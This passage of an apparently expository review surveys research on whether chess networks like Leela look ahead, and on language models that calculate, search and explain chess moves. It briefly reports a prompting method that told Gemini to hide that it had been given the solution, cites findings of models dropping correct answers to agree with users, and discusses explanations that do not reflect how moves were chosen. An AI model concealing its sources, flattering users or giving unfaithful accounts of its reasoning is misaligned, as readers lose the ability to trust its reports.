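- They kept it only if Leela gave each of these moves at least 50%.
- They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line would be close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

### One puzzle, step by step

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black can only reply by taking the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates by moving from d4 to h4. The knight move gives away a piece for nothing unless the rook can reach h4 afterwards. Leela receives only the position before the knight moves.

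The researchers used activation patching, a method that replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input. It works as follows:

1. A program makes many altered copies of the position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It keeps the copies in which Leela no longer likes the knight move but the weak network's opinion of it hardly falls. From these it picks the one that changes the weak network's output least. Here the altered square is h6.
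2. The researchers run Leela on the altered board and store its activations.
3. They run Leela on the original board, but at one layer they replace the activations of a single square with the stored ones. The forward pass then continues as usual.
4. They measure how much less probable the knight move has become, and repeat the procedure for every square and layer.

In the early layers, replacing the activations on h6 must have the largest effect, because the two boards differ only there. In the middle layers h4 matters most, and in the late layers g6 does. Information about the change on h6 therefore affects the knight move through h4, which the rook reaches only on White's next turn.

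The same pattern holds on average across the puzzles. The researchers measured effects in log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move.

At layer 10, patching the destination square of the third half-move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The comparison excluded this square, the altered square and the first move's destination. Patching the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

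The squares of the opponent's reply did not matter in this way. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious. Or suppressing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

### Carrying information back to the present move

If information on h4 influences a move to g6, some part of the network has to carry it there. In a transformer, components called attention heads do this by letting each square collect information from the others. Leela has 24 heads in each layer. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, and a high weight means that one square takes a lot of information from the other.

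The researchers patched the output of each attention head separately, and L12H12, the twelfth head in layer 12, had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its highest attention weight carried information from the destination square of the third half-move to that of the first.

They then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million such weights per position, yet removing one of them can change the chosen move. In most puzzles, though, the log odds fell by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

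Other heads appear to compute what a later move would achieve. Of the 360 heads, 22 have weights that follow the knight's moves, 27 the bishop's and 29 the rook's. If the third half-move puts a rook on some square, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving that square through the rook heads, except to the square the rook comes from. They did the same with knights and bishops, using only puzzles that continue beyond the third half-move. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads of a different piece, or blocking a random square, made little difference, so general damage to the network doesn't explain the result.

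### Reading the next move but one

Patching shows that a square matters, but not what information it holds. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict the third half-move, the player's next move after the present one. Unlike a linear probe for the current board, it compares two squares at a time. For every candidate square y, it computes

score(y) = (U · h(y)) · (V · h(t)).

Here t is the destination of the first half-move, h(y) and h(t) are the activations on the two squares, and U and V are tables of weights that the probe learns. The square with the highest score is the predicted destination. A second probe of the same form then predicts where the piece comes from. The design copies how L12H12 computes its attention weights.

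The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. The paper describes this as the accuracy for the optimal move two turns ahead, but its detailed results give the figure for that move's destination square. On a network with random weights, the same probe reached 15%.

As with probes for the current board, a random network is an easy baseline to beat. A trained network encodes many facts about the current position that could help a probe guess the player's next move, such as which squares a rook can safely reach. Training the same probe on a weaker chess network would have been a harder test. The 92% also applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one nearly forced line. In an ordinary position, the player's next move depends on the opponent's reply, so no probe could predict it as reliably.

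The interventions make up for much of this weakness, because the patching and the zeroed weights change Leela's choice of move when applied to the same squares from which the probe decodes the later move.

### What the choice of puzzles leaves open

The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solves and a weak network doesn't, which left 22,500. This filtering suits their aim of showing that look-ahead exists in some positions. It can't show how often Leela uses look-ahead, because most positions in a game are very different from these puzzles.

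The filter also favors sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the unfiltered ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. Almost all the measured effects were weaker when the two squares differed. In those puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other 4,095 weights together, the reverse of the main result. Part of what the researchers found may therefore be a mechanism specialized for sacrifices.

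Jenner and colleagues followed one line per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares different lines, so they claim look-ahead but not search.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied both questions in the same network, analyzing the fifth and seventh half-moves of longer puzzles, which are the player's third and fourth moves. The "moves" in the paper's claim that Leela looks "up to seven moves ahead" are half-moves.

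Cruz sorted the puzzles by the squares their moves land on. The knight-sacrifice puzzle is labeled 112 because the first two half-moves end on g6 and the third ends on a new square. The label 11223 describes a line in which a piece moves to one square and is captured there, the same happens on a second square, and the fifth half-move ends on a third.

In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the fifth half-move's destination changed Leela's choice, but the size of the effect varied greatly. It was strong in group 11223 and barely visible in group 11233, where the player's last move captures the piece that has just moved. There was only weak evidence that Leela represents the seventh half-move. Probes predicted it poorly, though better than on a random network, and Cruz believes it is near the limit of how far Leela can look ahead.

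L12H12 carried information back from the fifth and seventh half-moves as well as from the third. It responded more to the pattern of captures than to how far ahead they were, and it mattered most in lines that end in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, was more active in lines without checkmate. Cruz argues that a mechanism that works at several distances is more general than a separate rule for each. The results also fit a network that has learned a few common patterns of captures and applies them wherever they occur in a line.

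Cruz looked for evidence of search in 609 positions where Leela gave about half its probability to each of two good first moves, A and B. In many of them, patching the destination square of the third half-move in line B made Leela more likely to play A, and patching the corresponding square in line A made it more likely to play B. The later moves of both lines therefore affect the decision.

This doesn't show that Leela compares the lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens B raises A's probability. Two separate processes, each supporting its own first move, would produce the same result without comparing their outcomes. In positions where both lines followed the pattern that L12H12 responds to, the head seemed to carry information along each line independently. This suggests that Leela processes lines in parallel, which is more than following a single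 line but less than search as defined here. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that the last layer discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela often loses a solution after finding it, which one would not expect if look-ahead guided its moves. They read out the network's preferred move after every layer by switching off all later layers and passing the activations straight to the output step, a technique known as the logit lens.

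In a tournament between these truncated networks, the rating rose from 351 with no layers to about 1000 in the middle layers, 1670 after the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network. The top-ranked move often changed across layers. In one puzzle with a mate in two, captures ranked highest in early layers, a check in layer 9 and a quiet rook move in layer 12. The correct knight sacrifice ranked first only at the end.

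In other puzzles, an earlier layer preferred the correct move but the final output was wrong. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved, using filters that were otherwise the same as those of Jenner and colleagues.

Because the preferred move changes across the 15 layers, one layer could reach the right move by luck. For example, a layer that favors checks will solve many puzzles that begin with a check. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The third half-move's destination again had an unusually large influence, and the probe predicted it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate in two, Leela gave the correct move a probability of only 5.8%, and zeroing the single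 weight in L12H12 reduced it to 1.0%. Look-ahead evidently still supported the correct move, but something else outweighed it.

The researchers attribute the failure to a learned preference for safe play. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela played a quiet move, although most of the solutions were checks or captures and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer's last step. Leela also estimates each side's chances of winning, and in 97.0% of cases it rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose.

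To test their explanation, they used hand-written formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. They used the scores to calculate a direction in Leela's activations that reduces the weight it gives to the opponent's threats. Adding this direction at the second-last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With this edit, Leela solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 it had solved before. Adding random directions had much less effect.

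With the edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Puzzle solutions are usually aggressive, so pushing the network toward aggression helps even when there is no earlier solution to restore. The 71.7% figure therefore overstates how specifically the edit reverses the forgetting. The final layer's influence is still helpful overall, adding about 600 rating points in ordinary play.

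A mistake by the full Leela network is weak evidence that it failed to look ahead, because in forgotten puzzles its activations contain a calculation that can't be seen from its moves alone.

### The case against learned search

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the LessWrong user p.b. (2024) disputed the broader interpretation of the Leela experiments and argued that the results are equally consistent with the network recognizing multi-move patterns. For example, a pattern might link a knight sacrifice on g6 to a rook that can reach h4. A network that recognizes this pattern would need information about h4 to choose the knight move, so patching h4 would disrupt that choice even though the network had not calculated any moves ahead.

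An algorithm should generalize to unusual positions, whereas patterns have to be learned one by one. p.b. therefore used composed chess problems, which rarely resemble positions from games. Of 193,704 problems published by a German association for chess problems, 1,895 passed the filters and had exactly one winning move. In 1,274 of these, White could force checkmate in fewer than ten moves.

The test uses both of Leela's outputs, the move probabilities and the estimated chance of winning. If Leela chooses the first move because it has found the checkmate, its estimated chance of winning should also be close to 100%. If it instead recognizes a promising pattern, it may pick the right move with a lower estimate.

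Leela chose the right first move in just over half of the 1,895 problems. But its estimated chance of winning was only about 40% in the mating problems it solved, compared with about 30% in those it failed. The estimate did not depend on how many moves the mate took, and Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. The estimate did depend on material, falling to about zero when White was far behind in pieces, even in problems where Leela had played the winning move.

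A player who had calculated the mate would ignore the missing pieces. p.b. concludes that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles, but concedes that the results also fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead.

In the discussion below the post, Jenner replied that the problems may be too hard. Leela could find many first moves because they look natural, without working out why they succeed. The original study tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles that the weak network could solve. p.b. had considered a similar filter but feared being criticized for selecting positions on which networks do badly. Neither set of positions is representative, because Leela solves all the puzzles in the original study and composers designed p.b.'s problems to be hard to guess.

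The long mates are weak evidence against the look-ahead that the other studies measured. A mate in eight takes 15 half-moves, and Cruz found only a faint signal at the seventh. The mates in two are stronger evidence, because the checkmate comes on the third half-move, where Leela's look-ahead seemed strongest. If look-ahead worked reliably in such problems, the estimate should have been far above 40%.

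One possible explanation is that composed problems often allow the defender many replies, each of which requires a different checkmate. The solver then has to search through every reply, whereas in the filtered Lichess puzzles it is enough to follow one forced line. On this reading, p.b.'s result counts against a general search inside Leela but is compatible with look-ahead along forced lines. Both sides came close to this view. p.b. said that the post deliberately argued against "search" rather than look-ahead, and Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength.

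The estimated chance of winning is also an imperfect guide to what the network has computed. The work on forgotten puzzles shows that Leela's choice of move can contradict information in its earlier layers, and its estimate may too. Probing those layers for the checkmate in the composed problems would be a more direct test.

### Requested skill and depth in the network

Stronger human players tend to plan further ahead, so one might expect a network set to play better to look further ahead. Researchers can use Maia-3 to examine what changes inside such a network. Maia-3 learned to predict the moves of human players on Lichess. It receives the players' ratings, the current position and the seven positions before it, so it is also a board-input network. It uses the same design as newer Leela networks, which *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Like the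 older Leela network, this design treats the 64 squares as separate inputs.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, varied only the rating, from 700 to 2500, and left the network's weights unchanged. The version used has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. Litman removed each head in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

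depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect, where the sums run over all heads.

Litman first studied forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. The average depth increased with each step up in the requested rating. The total shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while the combined contribution of two deeper heads grew to 30% of the total effect on knight forks. Attention in one of these two heads seems to connect valuable pieces with the squares from which a knight could fork them.

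The shift to deeper layers need not mean that the network calculates further ahead, although Litman points out the parallel with human players. A deeper layer is a later stage of computation, not a later move in the game, and the study's own comparisons are evidence against deeper calculation. Blunders also shifted to deeper layers, by 0.21 to 0.32, even though they became less likely as the rating rose. In puzzles, the solution shifted further than the best alternative move by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, and the variation among these three is small enough to be chance. For sacrifices, which depend most on what follows, the gap was about zero. A head that recognizes the geometry of a fork could explain the results for knight forks without any look-ahead.

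### What exists for language models

No published study appears to have repeated the Leela experiments on a transcript model or on a general-purpose model playing chess. The interventions on transcript models described earlier changed the current board, not a later move.

Some studies have looked for information about upcoming text in the activations of ordinary language models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews work in which a linear probe could predict the likely tokens four positions ahead in GPT-2, but only at some layers. Small models showed little information about future tokens, and larger ones showed a modest amount. In a transcript model that writes each move as two tokens, four tokens would cover the present move and the opponent's reply, and the third half-move, which the Leela probe predicted, would begin with the fifth token.

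A probe could successfully predict a later move from a network's activations even if they do not encode that move. *ParaScopes* (2025), which studies what activations encode about future text, mentions a rival account known as "breadcrumbs", in which features that the model needs for its present token also happen to help predict later ones. In chess, a feature for "White is attacking the king" could help predict both the present move and the next.

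The best evidence of planning in a general-purpose model involves ordinary text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, in which researchers traced how parts of the model's computation influence one another. While writing a line of text, the model represented a goal in advance and chose the words leading up to it accordingly. This is evidence that a model trained to predict the next token can take account of what comes after it, but the study doesn't show whether the model does the same in chess, where an opponent chooses every other move.

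Sandmann and colleagues also cite studies of language models with findings similar to their forgotten puzzles. In these studies, a correct answer could be read from the middle layers, but later layers replaced it when the prompt included false examples, or because the model tended to agree with the user.

Applying the Leela tests to a transcript model would require new methods. Leela has separate activations for every square, so the researchers knew where to look for a future move. A transcript model has activations for each token of the game so far, and a future move has no token yet. Researchers would first have to find where the model stores a later move, if it stores one. They could then use tactical positions from outside the training games, remove the information about the later move while leaving the encoded board intact, and see whether the model still plays the sacrifice.

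## Calculation written out in words

A network that answers in a single forward pass has to finish its calculation by its last layer. A model that writes a chain of thought can write down a candidate move, the opponent's best reply and an assessment of the resulting position, then go back and try another move.

Suppose a model playing White first estimates a 62% chance of winning after move A and 55% after move B. It then writes out Black's most plausible replies and estimates White's chances after each one, getting 58%, 60% and 21% for the replies to A and 54%, 57% and 52% for the replies to B. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth 21% and B is worth 52%, and the model should switch from A to B. Here the model carries out minimax, the procedure chess engines use, in text.

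A network could also do this within one forward pass, but it would have to represent all six outcomes in its activations and compare them in a fixed number of layers. Cruz found only weak signs of the seventh half-move inside Leela, whereas a written line can continue up to the model's length limit. However, the written analysis may not show how the model chose its move, because the model may choose first and write the supporting analysis afterwards.

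### Search by an outside program and search in text

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of adding search to a language model. The model, MAV, has 2.7 billion parameters and the design of Google's Gemini models, but its training text contained only board games. The chess part consisted of 3.1 billion positions with engine estimates for 54.3 billion moves. MAV differs from transcript models because it receives the position as text, with one token per square, and unlike general-purpose models, it can't write ordinary English.

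Given a position, MAV lists moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then names the best. Given a position and a move, it writes the new position. On randomly generated boards that would never occur in a real game, the new position was correct 99.6% of the time. MAV can therefore keep track of the positions in a search without help from a chess program.

In external search, a separate program builds a tree of positions and calls MAV whenever it needs a judgement. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats these steps:

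1. The program starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that MAV hasn't evaluated.
2. MAV writes out that position, its legal moves and their estimated values.
3. The program adds the position to the tree and passes its value back up the line that led there.

One round of these steps is a simulation. After the last one, the program plays the move it has tried most often. To decide which move to follow in step 1, it picks the one with the highest

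average value + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

P is the weight MAV's estimates give the move in advance, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. A move that MAV rates highly but the program has rarely tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks each time the program tries the move.

| Simulations per move | Rating among the tested systems | Estimated engine-list rating | Seconds per move |
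|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1367 | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 1435 | 2988 | 40 |
| 250 | 1542 | 3088 | 114 |
| 500 | 1592 | 3131 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 3157 | 378 |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 3209 | 729 |

The first 100 simulations raised MAV's rating among the tested systems by 68 points, and each doubling after that added about 63 on average. With 2,000 simulations, MAV would be expected to score 88% against MAV without search. Search helped about as much in Chess960, where it added 324 points.

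Schultz and colleagues describe the result as Grandmaster-level chess, but the estimated ratings are based on a rating list for engines playing blitz, not on games against people. They warn that the ratings for the versions that search are inaccurate, because a system that needs up to 12 minutes per move couldn't play blitz. Its Stockfish opponents had two seconds per move. The comparison between versions of MAV is more reliable and shows that search improved a model that was already very strong.

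In internal search, the model searches without an outside program. Schultz and colleagues trained MAV further on engine-annotated search trees converted into text. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider in each position and how many moves ahead to look. The model then writes out the whole tree, starting with its estimates for the current position, followed by the positions after the leading moves, its estimates for those positions, and finally its chosen move.

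In one example from Schultz and colleagues, MAV's initial estimates favored a move to d6. After writing out the three leading moves and the resulting positions, the model switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Playing strength rose with the size of the written tree, up to four moves wide and two moves deep. A full tree of that size has 21 positions, so this search was far smaller than the external one. The results of the two searches aren't directly comparable, because Schultz and colleagues stopped the internal-search games once one side was 1,200 centipawns ahead.

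The plain-language summary of *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (ICML 2025) says that performance improves with more "thinking time", a phrase that covers two different abilities. In external search, a separate program chooses which lines to examine and compares them, so the system as a whole searches but the model only supplies judgements. In internal search, the model carries out the search itself.

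The gains from a larger written tree are good evidence that the text contributes to the move, because the model's weights stay the same and only the amount of writing changes. But the model may not be using the tree as intended, since extra tokens provide extra computation whatever they contain. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, but the values in those trees can still be wrong.

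### Rewards without enough chess knowledge

MAV learned chess from billions of graded moves. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether general-purpose models could learn to calculate from rewards alone. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method had worked well in mathematics.

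The models were Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each prompt contained a puzzle position as FEN, the legal moves and a reminder of how the pieces move. The model wrote eight answers per position, each with its reasoning followed by a move, and training favored the answers that scored better than the others.

Hwang and colleagues compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was the chance of winning after the move, as estimated by the 270-million-parameter network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. With the sparse reward, the model learns nothing about chess from a group of eight wrong answers, because all eight score the same. The dense reward still scores a harmless move higher than a blunder. It usually worked better, and the sparse reward failed completely for the smallest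 model and for Llama.

Even with dense rewards, the models stopped improving once they solved 25–30% of puzzles. Hwang and colleagues put human experts at 60–80%. To test whether the models lacked examples of good reasoning, the researchers trained two of them on about 1,000 explanations by OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. These models wrote more thorough analyses but stopped improving at a similar level, and Llama did worse than it had without the explanations.

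One printed answer compared candidate moves, as a calculation would, but got basic facts about the position wrong. White had a queen on e5 that could take an undefended rook on d4. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went through the legal moves in groups and classed that capture as a defensive move. It chose instead to take the pawn on d5, where Black could capture the queen with a pawn or a rook. It also credited White with two queens and a rook, although White had one queen and no rook.

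Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models had seen too little chess in their original training, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. Two further tests support these conclusions. All the original models scored 0% when asked for the FEN after one to five given moves. The versions trained to follow instructions scored 52–54% when asked to choose the better of two moves, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers removed the list of legal moves from the training prompts, the models learned nothing meaningful.

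The evidence for this explanation isn't conclusive. Formatting errors may account for some of the wrong FEN strings. The versions without instruction training scored between 13% and 43% on the two-move test, which suggests that many of their answers were unusable rather than wrong about chess. Training in UCI also gave much worse results than training in the notation used by PGN, although the rules and positions were the same. The study's limit of 25–30% applies to small models trained on 19,200 positions.

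Liu and colleagues tried to supply the missing knowledge before applying rewards. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models first on conversations about chess rules and tactics, then on selected games from their own test platform, and finally with reinforcement learning.

### Explanations written from the answer

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), Tang, Wen and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to create the missing examples. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash turn Stockfish's best line for each puzzle into prose. The "distillation" in the title means training one model on the output of another.

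Tang and colleagues gave Gemini the position, Stockfish's principal variation, and the puzzle's difficulty and theme (such as a fork). Gemini had to write 4 to 10 sentences as if it didn't know the solution, and never reveal that it had been given one. They call this "Feigned Discovery Prompting". They then trained Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, on about 39,000 of these explanations. The trained model, C1-4B, receives the position, a piece list and the legal moves, but not the variation, theme or difficulty.

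Qwen3-4B solved almost none of the 900 test puzzles before training. Training on explanations raised its score to 40.9%, and reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward then raised it to 48.1%. The improvement fits Hwang and colleagues' explanation, since rewards helped once the model could solve some puzzles. It also suggests that their 1,000 explanations from o3 were too few. Tang and colleagues' model reached only about 20% with 8,000 explanations and 29.7% with 16,000. However, the two studies used different base models, and Tang and colleagues scored only the first move, while Hwang and colleagues required the whole solution.

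C1-4B scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40.8% of the puzzles on its own. Tang and colleagues describe this as a student surpassing its teacher, although the moves used to train C1-4B came from Stockfish, which is far stronger than either model, and Gemini supplied only the wording.

The prose did affect the results. In the smaller experiments, dropping the instruction to feign discovery lowered the score from about 20% to 16.3%. Giving Gemini several candidate lines instead of only the best one lowered the score to 17.6%, which is surprising if the text is meant to teach a model to compare alternatives. Tang and colleagues think the extra lines added noise.

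The C1-4B paper describes its method as distilling the engine's full reasoning process, which is an overstatement. A principal variation is the result of Stockfish's search and omits nearly all the lines the engine rejected. Gemini made up the explanation of how to find the move after being given the answer. C1-4B's own explanations average 178 tokens, compared with about 12,200 for GPT-5 on the same puzzles, so they have room for a line or two but not for a broad search.

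Tang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the score on the easiest puzzles from 51% to 65%, but the score on the hardest fell from 26% to 22%. They suggest that the written reasoning for difficult positions may not capture why the move works, which would limit what reinforcement learning can improve. With only 100 puzzles at each level, the drop could also be due to chance.

C1-4B was skilled at puzzles but wasn't a competent player. In tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, it avoided a mistake on the first move in 43.2% of tactical puzzles and 38.8% of ordinary positions, and it lost all 32 of its games.

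### How QUEEN combines Leela with a language model

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton built QUEEN, which uses a Leela chess network with 240 million parameters to process the position. SmolLM3-3B, a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters, writes the explanation from the network's output. SmolLM3 had little or no chess training of its own.

A set of added layers, called the bridge, connects Leela to the language model. The bridge uses cross-attention to pass information from Leela's activations for the 64 squares to each text token at every second layer of the language model, up to layer 30. A gate keeps the bridge closed at the start of training so that random signals don't disturb the language model, then opens gradually as the bridge becomes useful.

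The language model first has to learn what Leela's activations mean. For this, the researchers froze both networks and trained only the bridge and new tokens for the squares and pieces. A program generated questions and exact answers for a curriculum of four stages:

| Stage | Example of a question | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the present board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
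| Moves on the present board | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Pieces after some moves | After bishop to h4, what is on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Moves after some moves | After the pawn reaches e4, what attacks d5? | 96.07% |

In the last two stages, the questions include up to eight moves, but Leela still receives only the original position. The language model therefore has to work out the resulting position itself, as it must when it writes out a line of play.

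The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations for 15,000 positions. They kept the 8,602 in which the recommended move was legal and not a mistake, and trained the combined model on them. The model was then rated 1782.

Seven rounds of self-improvement followed. They apply the principle behind minimax to explanations instead of numbers. If V is the winning chance of the player to move, counting a draw as half, then

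V(position) = the highest value of 1 − V(position after the move), over all legal moves.

A model that judges positions imperfectly can often improve its judgement by looking one move ahead and applying this formula. In each round, Bhaskar and colleagues did the same with text:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three poor, a program replaces the worst one with Stockfish's choice.
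2. The model explains the three positions that these moves lead to. If it makes a mistake in one of them, the process starts again from that position.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three explanations into one for the original position, with instructions to add nothing new.
4. A program compares the new main line with the old one at the point where they first differ, and discards the explanation if Stockfish prefers the old move.
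5. The model trains on the explanations that remain, between 150,000 and 285,000 per round.

The aim is for the model to write in one attempt what previously required writing four explanations and merging them. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346 and 2539, dropped to 2434, then rose to 2559 and 2697. Each rating is based on 32 games, so the drop may be due to chance, but the total gain of 915 points is far too large to be explained that way.

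### Whose chess knowledge is it?

Two ablations show how much the combined system depends on Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues ran them after the training on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations and before the rounds of self-improvement. In one, they removed Leela, gave the language model a complete written list of the pieces, and kept the question curriculum. In the other, they kept Leela but skipped the curriculum.

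| Version | First move not a mistake, 1,000 tactical puzzles | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 73.9% | 1782 |
| Position as text instead of Leela | 9.7% | 514 (floor) |
| No question curriculum | 1.3% | 514 (floor) |

The rating of 514 is only a floor for versions that lost every game, so the puzzle scores are more informative.

The text-only version lacks what Leela computes from the position, such as which threats matter and which moves look good. The written list contains the same facts about the position as the FEN string that Leela receives, so missing information about the pieces doesn't explain the drop from 73.9% to 9.7%. The other ablation shows that the language model can't use what Leela computes until it has learned to read Leela's activations.

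Despite these results, a small model can learn to find acceptable moves from text. C1-4B, which is about the same size and also receives the position as text, found an acceptable first move in 43.2% of the same puzzles after training on many more explanations. Further training might have improved the text-only version of QUEEN as well.

Stockfish also helps train QUEEN. Throughout training, it supplies better moves and rejects bad explanations, and its evaluations replace the model's own numbers. QUEEN plays without Stockfish or Qwen. GPT-5.6 Sol can be replaced. In one variant, the researchers instead built the first explanations from engine lines and template sentences about features such as king safety, including plausible human mistakes and their refutations. Over three rounds, this variant rose from 2115 to 2497, while the original rose from 1782 to 2346.

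QUEEN's strength therefore comes from Leela's analysis of the position, Stockfish's corrections and a language model that has learned to work with both. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that the language model does not merely copy Leela's preferred move and add a justification, because QUEEN often picks a different move where several are good. This rules out exact copying, but an imperfect copy of Leela would also pick different moves most often where several are almost equally good.

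### Strong moves with weak reasons

A model can play a good move and explain it badly. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model correctly chose a checkmating queen move to g7, but its explanation had Black's king in the center of the board instead of in the corner on h8. The prompt had listed the move as "Qg7#", where # means checkmate, so the model could have chosen it without calculation.

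QUEEN shows a milder version of this gap. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade explanations from 1 to 5 on structural and conceptual coherence. Structural coherence measures whether an explanation covers the important alternatives and replies. Conceptual coherence measures whether it uses ideas such as forks and pins correctly, invents nothing, and describes each move's purpose accurately.

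| Model | Structural coherence | Conceptual coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

QUEEN is by far the strongest player of the five, but its conceptual coherence is lower than that of all three frontier models, including Luna, which is rated 875 points below it. A likely reason is that, during training, Stockfish checks the moves in each new explanation but can't check a sentence that calls one of them a fork. An explanation that wrongly calls a good move a fork can therefore pass the filter and become training material for the next round.

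The choice of judge weakens this test. GPT-5.6 Sol graded its own explanations along with the others and gave them the highest mark for conceptual coherence, and its errors about chess could also affect the marks. But a bias toward its own style wouldn't explain why it rated Gemini and Luna above QUEEN.

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that led to the choice, and a coherent explanation may not be faithful. For example, a true statement about a pin can explain a move well to a student even if the pin played no part in how the model selected it.

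### Testing explanations of endgame moves

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested how models' explanations relate to their moves on 200 Lichess endgame puzzles. General-purpose models from six families gave a move and an explanation under three prompts, asking for a brief explanation, a calculation or a lesson. The main analyses use the answers of GPT-4.1 Mini, whose moves matched the puzzle solutions only 8% of the time.

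The behavioral test measures whether an explanation contains enough information to identify the move. Parfenova removed all explicit mentions of moves, gave the position and the remaining text to a decoder model, and asked it which move the text was about. When GPT-4.1 Mini decoded its own explanations, its answer matched the move it had originally chosen in 38–40% of cases and the correct solution in only 6–9%.

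That 38–40% may owe little to the explanation, because the same model may simply choose the same move again when it sees the same position. With Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3 32B as the decoder, the figure fell to between 6% and 10%. Control tests with these two decoders on 50 of the puzzles show where the information comes from:

| What the decoder receives | Llama 3.3 70B names the chosen move | Qwen3 32B names the chosen move |
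|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation with moves removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Nearly all the useful information was in the explicit mentions of the move. Without them, the reasons added so little that the gain could be chance. The figures are low partly because both decoders often failed to return a readable move, which Parfenova counted as wrong.

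For the token-level test, Qwen2.5 32B scored every legal move on the same 50 puzzles. A move's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the highest-scoring move is the model's most probable continuation of the prompt. Parfenova then measured how the ranking changed when the prompt also contained an explanation by GPT-4.1 Mini. The masking in this test also removed the names of squares. Each cell gives the results for brief, calculating and teaching explanations, in that order.

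| Added to the position | Correct move in the top three | GPT-4.1 Mini's move ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42%, 40%, 36% | 8%, 10%, 10% |
| Masked explanation | 36%, 42%, 36% | 12%, 10%, 14% |
| Explanation from another puzzle | 26%, 22%, 30% | 6%, 4%, 8% |
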